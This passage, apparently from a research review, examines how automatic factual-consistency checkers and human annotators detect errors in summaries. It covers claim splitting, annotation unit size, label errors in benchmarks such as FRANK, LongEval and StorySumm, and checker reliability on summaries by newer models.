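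MiniCheck lost accuracy because it raised more false alarms. Its published recall and balanced accuracy imply that the false-alarm rate rose from 27% to 47%, while the share of errors it missed fell only from 13% to 11%.

On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers averaging 67 tokens, splitting mainly made the same MiniCheck model pass more answers. Hu and colleagues also report a large improvement here, with F1 rising from 48.1% to between 67.5% and 68.1%. But a checker that passed every answer would have an F1 of about 70%, because just over half are correct. Balanced accuracy rose by at most 2.1 points, and with the FActScore method it fell slightly.

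Their most useful experiment varied the length of the text separately from the number of pieces it was divided into. They made 3,000 texts, each combining one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers, and had GPT-4o divide each text into a fixed number of pieces. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 5 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
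|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only lowered the score. Splitting longer texts raised it, but the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences, apart from one tie. Splitting may still help with a long sentence that contains many facts, since the sentences in this test were already individual claims.

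The pieces were also checked against separately retrieved evidence, whereas a summary checker usually checks every claim against the same source. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. On one dataset, splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points when each part had its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when all parts shared the same evidence. On another dataset, splitting with shared evidence lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points. Even good extraction may therefore add little when the checker uses the same document for every claim.

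*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions drew the model's focus away from the central fact.

### Detectors that use the model's own uncertainty

Some detectors estimate how uncertain the model was about its text, without checking the text against a source. These estimates don't measure factual consistency, because a model can be confident in a false statement or in a true one that the source doesn't contain.

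In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs write biographies and answers about science and geography. Each LLM then answered each question ten more times. One of the best detectors scored each claim or sentence by how strongly, on average, those extra answers entailed it.

Claims were easier to judge than sentences. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the best ROC-AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.716 for sentences. But claims and sentences had separate labels. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences, because one wrong claim can make a whole sentence incorrect. Bouchard and colleagues also left out subjective claims but kept every sentence. So the results don't show that splitting a sentence into claims gives a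 better verdict on that sentence.

Sentences did better in seven of the ten combinations when the detector turned each unit into a question and compared repeated answers. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to a question about Ryan's profession, which has several correct answers because Ryan is also a comedian and writer. Different correct answers then look like uncertainty. A sentence that lists all the professions avoids this problem.

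*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words. Its detector averages the confidence of each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest average, whereas perplexity averages over the whole answer. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods had almost equal ROC-AUCs on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, at 82.6% and 82.5%. On SQuAD, whose questions are about a given passage, the word-pair detector scored 84.0% and perplexity only 38.8%.

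The best unit therefore varies with the task for these detectors too. Dilution can't fully explain the SQuAD result, because it would push the score towards 50%, not below it. Differences in answer length may also contribute. On answers and summaries from RAGTruth, where people had marked errors by comparing the text with a source, the word-pair detector scored only 58.7%. It missed a confident but unsupported instruction to bake eggs in the oven.

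### Whether locating the error justifies the cost

For a pass-or-fail verdict, these results give little reason to split sentences when the checker is already strong. Splitting may help a weak checker, but a better threshold or model is likely to help more. Splitting is easier to justify when someone will correct the text, because a flagged claim shows which detail to look up, if the claim was extracted accurately.

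A cheaper first step is to find the sentence that contains the error. *MiniCheck* compares GPT-4 checking sentences separately with GPT-4 labeling them all in one call, using Tang and colleagues' dialogue summaries. For interviews, balanced accuracy was 71.4% with separate calls and 72.3% with one call. For council meetings, it was 79.9% with separate calls and 79.7% with one call. Using a single call cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72.

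A system could check whole sentences first and split only the ones it flags. At GPT-4's prices in the ten-dataset test, this would cost about $149 if a fifth of the sentences were split, compared with $212 for splitting them all. It would locate errors within the flagged sentences but wouldn't catch any that the first check missed.

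## How human annotators do with small and large units

Researchers measure a checker's accuracy against human labels. If people overlook errors when they judge a whole summary, a checker that correctly flags those errors will score lower. Annotators tend to agree more when they judge small units, but the evidence that they also find more errors is much weaker.

### Agreement on clauses and on whole summaries

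*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared rating whole summaries with judging them clause by clause, using 120 summaries, averaging over 200 words, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In the first method, three people each gave the whole summary a single rating, from 1 to 100 for stories and on a five-point scale for papers. In the second, three people marked every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

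| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Papers, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

These figures exaggerate the benefit of small units, because averaging many yes-or-no answers narrows the spread regardless of how good the answers are. A summary of this length has roughly 20 clauses. If annotators tossed a coin for each one, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 18.5 for whole-story ratings. The five-point scale widens the spread, since the standard deviation is already about 12 points when one of three annotators differs from the other two by a single step.

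The clause annotators agreed more often than chance would predict. All three gave the same answer for 82% of clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the paper summaries, whereas three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for the story summaries and 0.53 for the paper summaries. But different people judged the clauses and rated the whole summaries, so the size of the unit may not be the only reason for the difference in spread.

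*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by having the same six physicians use both methods. They rated 300 answers to patients' questions as a whole and sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer. Agreement on medical correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 or 0.88 for sentences, depending on how the researchers scored the sentence ratings. Agreement on relevance was higher for whole answers, at 0.71 compared with about 0.3 for sentences. Physicians can often judge a sentence's correctness on its own, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

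The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which doesn't adjust for how often raters choose each label, and the average sentence-level correctness score was about 0.97. Raters who marked 97% of answers as correct at random would reach a kappa of 0.88. The raters also judged correctness against medical knowledge, not a source document.

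Raters weren't more lenient with whole answers, either. Answers written by physicians scored 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters of whole answers preferred the longer, more elaborate ones from language models. A single rating can therefore reflect qualities other than the one researchers asked about.

The FRANK dataset, which several of the checker experiments used, has labels for each sentence. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, chose this design after a pilot in which annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries, though they give no figures for it. Three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 sentences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. The minimum possible is 67% when three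 people answer a yes-or-no question, and an average of 91% means that one of the three dissented on about 27% of sentences. The majority label agreed with an expert's much more closely than the workers agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 judgments.

### Reducing the work

Judging small units takes longer. The physicians spent an average of 460 seconds on an answer when they rated up to six of its sentences, and 239 seconds when they rated it as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the resulting scores correlated above 0.8 with those from rating up to six.

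Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept a random half of the clause judgments. The Kendall correlation between the resulting scores and the full scores, which measures how similarly they rank the summaries, was 0.78 to 0.89. Part of this correlation is automatic because the full scores include the sampled judgments. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. For summaries of papers, whole-summary ratings were more consistent than clause judgments once the sample fell to 30% of clauses or fewer.

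Checking a sample of a summary's clauses works for scoring its quality but poorly for detecting whether it contains any error. If one of 20 clauses is wrong, an annotator who reads half of them has a 50% chance of seeing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limit for summaries with few errors, but argue that the summarizers of the time made many.

Highlighting relevant parts of the source helped less than expected. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 100 clauses, inserting errors such as a swapped name or a negation into half of them. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them. Automatic highlights saved time on the first few clauses of a summary but not overall, perhaps because annotators soon got to know the source. Most annotators who answered a questionnaire said the highlights alone weren't enough. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025)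 nevertheless describes finding the evidence as the slowest part of the work, and its annotation tool highlights passages for each sentence.

### Errors that each method missed

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, looked at which errors annotators found, and not only at how well they agreed. They collected 96 summaries that language models had written of short stories from Reddit, and labeled them in three ways:

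- *Line by line.* Three freelancers judged every sentence. A summary failed if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.
- *Experts.* Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a common verdict.
- *With suggestions.* GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers considered them before judging the whole summary.

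Subbiah and colleagues then merged the results by accepting every error from the first two methods and reviewing those from the third. This gave them 60 flawed summaries.

| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Flawed summaries found, out of 60 | Flags rejected on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line by line | 0.85 | 35 | not reviewed |
| Experts | 0.27 | 43 | not reviewed |
| With suggestions | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

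The line-by-line workers agreed almost perfectly but missed 25 flawed summaries. The experts found 19 flawed summaries that these workers had missed, but overlooked 11 that the workers had caught. All three experts initially gave the same verdict on only 46% of summaries.

The experts had more experience and talked to each other, and the third group had GPT-4's help, so these results don't show that people find more errors when they judge a summary as a whole. A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of unit size. In it, four freelancers gave a single verdict on each of 33 of the summaries, without suggestions. They found 12 of the 25 flawed summaries, and the line-by-line workers found 15. However, the merged list automatically includes everything the line-by-line workers found, which favours them, and a difference of three summaries could easily be chance.

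The choice of annotators seems to matter at least as much as the size of the unit. When Subbiah and colleagues gave the same whole-summary task to different groups, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of summaries, freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

#### Errors that need more than one sentence

Readers can find some errors only by combining sentences of the summary or of the source. In one story, the narrator invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day and keeps saying that her heart is his. The reader learns only at the end that he means to eat it. Workers who checked line by line accepted a summary in which he "dreams of finding love". They had the whole story, so checking one line at a time didn't hide the error, but a checker with only the opening could not have found it.

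In another story, a man turns the main character down and his husband insults her. The summary attributes both actions to the same man, and only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions noticed the error. Only the line-by-line workers noticed that a summary switched between "he" and "her" for the same narrator. They could see the rest of the summary while they judged each line, which may have helped. Subbiah and colleagues didn't count such errors separately, so their results don't show which method is better at finding them.

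FRANK's annotators also saw each sentence within the full summary, because Pagnoni and colleagues wanted them to catch wrong links between sentences. References with a wrong or missing antecedent, such as a "they" that could refer to nobody in the text, were one of the two most common types of error in the CNN/DM summaries. Annotators can therefore label individual sentences while seeing the whole text. The physicians also saw each sentence highlighted within the whole answer, but Bologna and colleagues still warn that sentence ratings may miss mistakes that lie between sentences, for instance in dosages.

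### What agreement can show

High agreement shows that annotators understand a task the same way and that a new group with the same training would probably produce similar labels. It also makes averages more precise. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because annotators who all overlook the same subtle detail will still agree.

Majority voting can make this worse. Suppose that each of three annotators has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error. The chance that at least two notice it is

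$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 22\%$$

The chance that at least one annotator notices the error is 66%. Majority voting removes careless flags, but it also discards most of the errors that only one careful reader found. Collecting every flag and then checking each one, as Subbiah and colleagues did with GPT-4's suggestions, keeps more of these errors but requires extra review.

The voting rule alone can decide the label. If three annotators each flag a different sentence in a three-sentence summary, *TRUE* would label the summary consistent, because it first takes the majority verdict on each FRANK sentence. Laban and colleagues would label it inconsistent, because they take a majority vote on the whole summary.

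Shared mistakes also reduce the value of extra opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The ten judges were therefore worth only about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By the same formula, three human annotators whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be worth 1.5 independent ones.

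### How missed errors change a checker's score

Suppose that 40 of 100 summaries are flawed, and that annotators who judge whole summaries notice only 20 of the 40. That is close to the rate in the test with single verdicts, where freelancers found 12 of 25. The benchmark then has 20 summaries labeled inconsistent and 80 labeled consistent, but 20 of those 80 are flawed.

A strict checker and a lenient one each pass 54 of the 60 clean summaries and catch 18 of the 20 errors the annotators noticed. They differ only on the errors the annotators missed.

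| Checker | Missed by annotators, caught by checker | True balanced accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 of 20 | 90% | 80% |
| Lenient | 2 of 20 | 70% | 90% |

The benchmark counts 18 of the strict checker's correct flags as false alarms. The strict checker's measured accuracy on "consistent" summaries is therefore 56 out of 80, or 70%, while the lenient checker's is 72 out of 80, or 90%, so the benchmark wrongly ranks the lenient checker higher. If sentence-level checking finds more of the subtle errors that people overlook, labels like these will understate its advantage.

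The StorySumm results show a milder version of this effect. GPT-4's balanced accuracy against the line-by-line labels was 63.0% when it gave one verdict per summary and 67.1% when it judged extracted claims separately. Against the merged labels, the scores were 57.8% and 65.3%. The advantage of checking claims separately grew from 4.1 to 7.5 points, though with only 96 summaries the change may be partly due to chance.

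### Label errors in existing benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues looked for missed errors in four benchmarks by selecting texts labeled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five of their LLM judges flagged. These made up 2% of the "faithful" texts in a set of CNN/DM summaries, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in a mixed set of mostly answers to questions. A manual review of some flagged sentences confirmed between 50% and 89% of them as errors.

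Not all of this is evidence against whole-summary labels. HaluEval's "faithful" texts are the news outlets' own summaries, which got that label automatically, and many of the CNN/DM labels come from annotations of sentences or shorter passages. In the mixed set, software had often split the text into fragments. The 2% and 7% are also low partly because the test required all five judges to agree.

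Sentence labels can also miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues split sentences from Tang and colleagues' dialogue summaries into smaller claims, all five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that linguists had accepted. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed errors in four, including a reference to Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. If the same proportion held for the rest of these sentences, about 6% of accepted sentences would contain errors, but ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

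Annotators also make the opposite mistake of rejecting statements that the source supports. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). Among the CNN/DM examples, correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases reduced the number labeled unsupported from 47 to 21 and raised the number labeled supported from 47 to 62. The original labels would have unfairly lowered a lenient checker's score on these examples.

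The cleaned labels changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck's macro F1 score rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, but the larger models gained more, so it fell from second to fifth of nine. Part of the larger models' gain may come from how the labels were cleaned. Seo and colleagues reviewed only examples where at least one of four LLMs disagreed with the label, so they couldn't find mistakes that all four LLMs shared with the annotators. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other LLMs may make similar mistakes.

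*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method on four datasets from *TRUE* and found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of examples. Among the summaries, 16.9% were mislabeled, so even a perfect checker would score only about 83% accuracy on them. Correcting the labels raised LLMs' measured performance by up to 15%. Nearly all of these summaries are single sentences, so annotators made mistakes even on small units.

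## Benchmark studies of whether the metrics can be relied on

Most people choose a checker by its published benchmark scores, because labeling their own summaries is expensive. This works only if a checker that does well on one dataset, or with one kind of label, also does well on others. Several studies have tested this by running existing checkers on existing datasets. These studies cover a wider range of texts than the controlled experiments, but their datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in results.

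### Sentence rankings and summary rankings

Zhong and Litman ran 11 checkers on four datasets of long documents. Each checker scored the summaries one sentence at a time, and a summary's score was the mean of its sentence scores or, for LLM judges, the share of sentences they accepted. The study therefore tests whether the checkers that are best at spotting wrong sentences also give the best summary scores, but it doesn't test checkers that give one verdict on a whole summary.

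The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the two orderings of the 11 checkers. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Source documents | Summaries | Average sentences per summary | Summarizers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm | government reports, arXiv papers | 293 | 15 and 6 | older models | −0.11 |
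| Ramprasad and colleagues' dataset | bills, medical papers | 200 | 3 and 4 | Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 | 0.51 |
| LongEval | stories, medical papers | 80 | 19 and 8 | older models | 0.86 |
| UniSumEval | five kinds | 980 | 4 to 7 | nine models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo | 0.72 |

Only the correlations for LongEval and UniSumEval are statistically significant. With 11 checkers, the correlation of −0.11 for DiverSumm has a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.5. This interval understates the uncertainty, because six of the 11 checkers are versions of two models.

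On DiverSumm, the sentence and summary results disagree most clearly for Bespoke-MiniCheck, a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. Its ROC-AUC is 76.5% for sentences, the fourth best, but 61.9% for summaries, the second worst. Much of this drop comes from mixing government reports with arXiv papers, since its summary ROC-AUC is 79.6% for the reports alone and 74.8% for the papers alone. The combined figure also depends on how summaries of reports score against summaries of papers, so it falls if the checker gives flawed summaries of one kind higher scores than clean summaries of the other. Mixing had the opposite effect on the smaller MiniCheck model, which scored 74.6% and 77.2% separately but 88.1% on the mixture.

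Mixing kinds of documents is only part of the explanation. When the checkers are ranked by their summary scores on one kind at a time, the correlation with the sentence ranking is still only about 0.1 for government reports and 0.2 for arXiv papers.

The table can't show why sentence rankings carry over to summaries on some datasets but not others. DiverSumm and LongEval both contain long summaries by older models but gave opposite results. They differ in subject, error rate and how annotators labeled them, and any of these could be responsible. In Ramprasad and colleagues' dataset, the two experts for each kind of document barely agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.17 and 0.11), so noisy labels may have weakened the correlation there. Isolating the effect of the unit requires a controlled experiment.

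A single checker's results vary just as much between datasets. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics on seven datasets and found that SummaC-Conv agreed best with human judgments of factual consistency on SummEval's news summaries and on arXiv papers. The same method had done no better than guessing on Lattimer and colleagues' TV scripts.

### Most flags were false alarms

Zhong and Litman also counted how many sentences some of the checkers flagged in UniSumEval, where annotators had found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences. The last three columns are calculated from the published detection rates for each type of error.

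| Checker | Sentences flagged | Real errors among them | Share of all errors found | Flags that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 904 | 154 | 39% | 83% |
| FineSurE | 1,129 | 285 | 73% | 75% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, re-weighted | 1,179 | 253 | 65% | 79% |

Over 75% of the sentences FineSurE flagged were labeled "consistent", partly because errors are rare in UniSumEval. A checker that flagged sentences at random would be wrong 93% of the time, so FineSurE's flags are still more than three times as likely to be right as random ones. But FineSurE flags about 17% of correct sentences. If those false alarms were independent, the any-error rule would flag almost two-thirds of correct summaries of average length.

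Some of the false alarms may be mistakes in the labels. Zhong and Litman looked at the 200 sentences in DiverSumm that the most checkers had misjudged. Annotators had labeled 177 of them as consistent, but many of these labels were doubtful. For example, one sentence labeled "no error" broke off in the middle of a phrase.

### Summaries by newer models

Checkers did much worse on summaries by more capable models. Zhong and Litman divided UniSumEval by summarizer and measured the Pearson correlation between each checker's scores and human scores.

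| Checker | Older models | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

Only Gemini's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human scores for summaries written by the proprietary LLMs (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1).

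One reason is that these summaries contain few errors. The published detection rates imply only 56 wrong sentences in the roughly 330 summaries that the three models wrote. When nearly every summary has a human score of 100%, a few sentences determine the correlation.

But the checkers also missed most of the errors. On average, GPT-4o, Gemini and Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 97% of the correct sentences but caught only 7% of the statements that were not in the source, about 3 out of 42. The older specialised checkers caught 37% of these statements but accepted only 68% of the correct sentences.

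Some of these errors are debatable. GPT-4 wrote that a story explores themes such as isolation and the ethical dilemmas of colonization, and annotators marked this as unsupported because the story doesn't state it. Tang and colleagues, who count a claim as supported if the document implies it, might have labeled the sentence as supported.

### Percentages or yes-or-no labels

Zhong and Litman ranked the checkers against two versions of the human labels. They used ROC-AUC for the binary labels, which follow the any-error rule, and Pearson correlation for the continuous labels, which give the percentage of consistent sentences (or clauses, in LongEval). The two rankings were nearly the same on UniSumEval (a rank correlation of 0.99) and DiverSumm (0.89), but unrelated on LongEval (−0.09) and Ramprasad and colleagues' dataset (−0.18).

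LongEval shows how much information binary labels can lose. Judging by the published scores, only 5 of its 80 summaries are free of errors. ROC-AUC compares each of these 5 with each of the 75 flawed summaries, so it uses only 375 of the 3,160 possible pairs and ignores all differences among the flawed summaries. INFUSE had the highest ROC-AUC on LongEval (96.5%) but the lowest Pearson correlation (0.72), so it was good at recognizing the error-free summaries but worse than the other metrics at grading the rest.

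Zhong and Litman passed a summary if its mean score was above 0.5, so dilution lowers balanced accuracy in their study. This is probably why Gemini had a balanced accuracy of only 52.2% on UniSumEval despite a ROC-AUC of 71.2%. The low accuracies therefore aren't good evidence against binary labels in general.

Continuous labels add little when summaries are short, because a three-sentence summary can have only four different percentages. The same is true when almost all summaries have the same score, as those from the proprietary LLMs do. Continuous labels are also better suited to scoring quality than to flagging errors.

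Of the four datasets, LongEval comes closest to Zhong and Litman's exception for datasets with mostly inconsistent sentences, but its binary labels are the least informative. Its continuous results also need caution, because part of MiniCheck's Pearson correlation of 0.80 on the whole dataset comes from telling summaries of stories apart from summaries of medical papers. The correlation is only 0.52 for stories and 0.41 for medical papers.

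### Weighting sentences by their place in the text

A plain mean gives every sentence equal weight, although errors may be more common in some parts of a summary than in others. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, an earlier paper by Zhong and Litman, uses rhetorical structure theory to look for such patterns. A parser divides a text into short units, roughly clauses, joins them into a tree, and labels each part as central (a nucleus) or supporting (a satellite). In "The library will close because the roof leaks", "The library will close" is the nucleus and "because the roof leaks" is the satellite.

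In DiverSumm, wrong sentences tended to lie further from the main point of the summary. They had clearly lower depth scores, which measure how close a sentence's most important unit is to the root of the tree. They were also somewhat more complex. Of the sentences with a wrong name or number, 79% had an internal tree structure, compared with 69% of correct sentences.

The method uses both patterns to adjust the sentence scores before averaging them. If *s* is a sentence's original score, *x* its depth score, *x̄* the average depth score in the summary and *h* the height of the sentence's own tree, the new score is

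$$s^* = \left(s^{\,1+(\bar{x}-x)}\right)^{1+\alpha h}$$

Zhong and Litman set α to 1 after trying different values on part of DiverSumm. If a sentence scores 0.8 and its depth score is 0.2 below average, the first exponent is 1.2, which lowers the score to 0.77. If the sentence's tree has a height of 2, the second exponent is 3 and the final score is 0.45. A simple sentence of average depth would keep its score of 0.8. The method lowers the scores of complicated sentences whether or not they are wrong, unless the checker gives them a score of 1.

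It can be combined with the structural segments that replace AlignScore's and MiniCheck's usual chunks. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent.

| Source | MiniCheck, plain | Re-weighted | Re-weighted, with segments | AlignScore, plain | Re-weighted | Re-weighted, with segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 78.7 | 79.4 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Government reports | 83.2 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
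| Sets of news articles | 57.7 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| Legal opinions | 61.1 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 59.8 |

Re-weighting alone changed most results by less than 2 points. Its largest gain in the table was 3.7 points, for AlignScore on arXiv papers, while INFUSE gained 6.2 points on the same papers. Re-weighting made little difference to news summaries of one to three sentences, which have almost no structure to use. Combining both steps helped most when each had helped separately, and could hurt results when one of them hadn't.

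Later results suggest that the method works poorly on some kinds of summary. In Zhong and Litman's larger comparison, adding both steps to Bespoke-MiniCheck raised its summary ROC-AUC on DiverSumm from 61.9% to 89.7%, but lowered its Pearson correlation on UniSumEval from 0.41 to 0.17. The settings came from DiverSumm, so the gain there may be partly because they fit its reports and papers well.

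### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A checker should give similar scores to summaries with the same meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* tested six metrics on human-written summaries of 260 science fiction stories, 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 100 sets of computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, making it more concise, rephrasing it with negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

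Scores changed most for the legal summaries. The table gives average scores for four of the metrics, including UniEval, a T5 model that answers questions about a summary's quality.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | More concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (Bespoke) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
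| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

AlignScore dropped by 0.14 when only the wording changed, enough to move many summaries across a fixed threshold. MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed much less, except on the negated versions.

The negation result may be misleading. The researchers asked GPT-4o to add negations to the summaries without changing their meaning, but it often failed. One original summary said that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite said that they don't. An entailment model that compared the rewrites with the originals marked 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, compared with at most 5% for the other rewrites. The researchers argue that such sentences can still be faithful within the whole summary, but a lower score was correct where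 a rewrite reversed the meaning.

Two other rewrites show how the division into sentences affects a score. Simplifying a summary, which spreads the same facts over shorter sentences, raised SummaC-ZS's average from 0.38 to 0.47, while making it more concise lowered the average to 0.32. Both rewrites also changed the wording, so sentence length may not be the only cause. Adding a sentence from the source raised the average to 0.48. Averaging alone would produce about the same increase, since the legal summaries have 4.2 sentences on average and one more sentence with a perfect score would raise the mean from 0.38 to 0.50.

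### More context makes a checker accept more

The same study varied how much of the source the metrics received. For the legal summaries, Bespoke-MiniCheck's average score was 0.47 with single retrieved sentences, 0.60 with two neighbouring sentences on each side, and 0.84 with the whole document. For the stories, the averages were 0.11, 0.19 and 0.56. The test included no false summaries, so it is unclear whether these higher scores, or AlignScore's rising scores in the same test, came with more missed errors.

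In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran the same model on human-labeled claims, first with the full source document and then with 500-token chunks of it. For documents of more than 500 words, the model marked claims as supported about 6% less often when it received chunks. With chunks, it wrongly rejected more supported claims but also caught more unsupported ones. Because the claims, labels and model stay the same, this is better evidence about the effect of source context than a comparison between datasets.

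The effect was strongest when chunking separated words that the claim shares with the document. On 8 of 11 datasets, the model changed its verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of such claims. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%.

#### Dense claims

A general claim may draw on many parts of a document and have no single passage that supports it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* estimated how general each summary sentence is from its average similarity to all *n* sentences of the source:

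$$\text{Sim}(s, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(e_s, e_i)$$

Here *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>i</sub>* are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the summary sentence and the *i*th source sentence. Their cosine is close to 1 when the two sentences have similar meanings.

For legal judgments, scores fell as this similarity rose, most sharply for AlignScore and for BARTScore, which is based on how probable the summary's wording is given the source. The decline was weaker for stories. UniEval and MiniCheck were more stable. Experts wrote the summaries, so the lower scores are probably false alarms, which suggests that checkers are less reliable when a sentence condenses a large part of the source.

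For the computer science papers, many metrics gave higher scores to general claims. The researchers suggest that several papers may repeat the same point, so several passages may each fully support a claim that resembles many source sentences. Similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence is scattered or repeated.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Godbole and Jia compared five checkers on Tang and colleagues' interview summaries. All five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72% on single sentences, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated how often the summarizers made errors, while the RoBERTa-based MiniCheck overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate for one summarizer was 12.9 points too low for sentences, and its worst estimate for whole summaries was 29.8 points too low. Mistakes about single sentences add up under the any-error rule, which counts a summary as wrong if any sentence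 in it is wrong.

A short calculation shows why one checker can overestimate errors on one dataset and underestimate them on another. If a share *e* of sentences is wrong, and the checker misses a share *m* of the errors and flags a share *f* of the correct sentences, the share it flags is

$$e(1-m) + (1-e)f$$

The share of sentences a checker flags equals the true error rate, *e*, only when *e* = *f*/(*f* + *m*). On UniSumEval, FineSurE flagged 17% of correct sentences (*f*) and missed 27% of wrong ones (*m*), so its estimate would be right if about 39% of sentences were wrong. Only 7% were, and it flagged 21%. With the same *f* and *m*, it would flag too few sentences on a dataset where more than 39% were wrong. Zhong and Litman found the same pattern. The checkers they examined most closely scored summaries too low on DiverSumm, where about a tenth of sentences are wrong, and too high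 on LongEval, where errors are much more common.

Changing the threshold can bring the estimated error rate closer to the true rate, but the right threshold depends on what it is used for. Godbole and Jia tuned Bespoke-MiniCheck's threshold so that its estimated error rate matched the labels for one model's output from RAGTruth. They then tested that threshold on the other models. For news summaries, the average gap between estimated and true error rates fell from 3.9 to 1.9 points. When they instead chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the gap grew to 14.8 points.

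### Rankings by annotation unit

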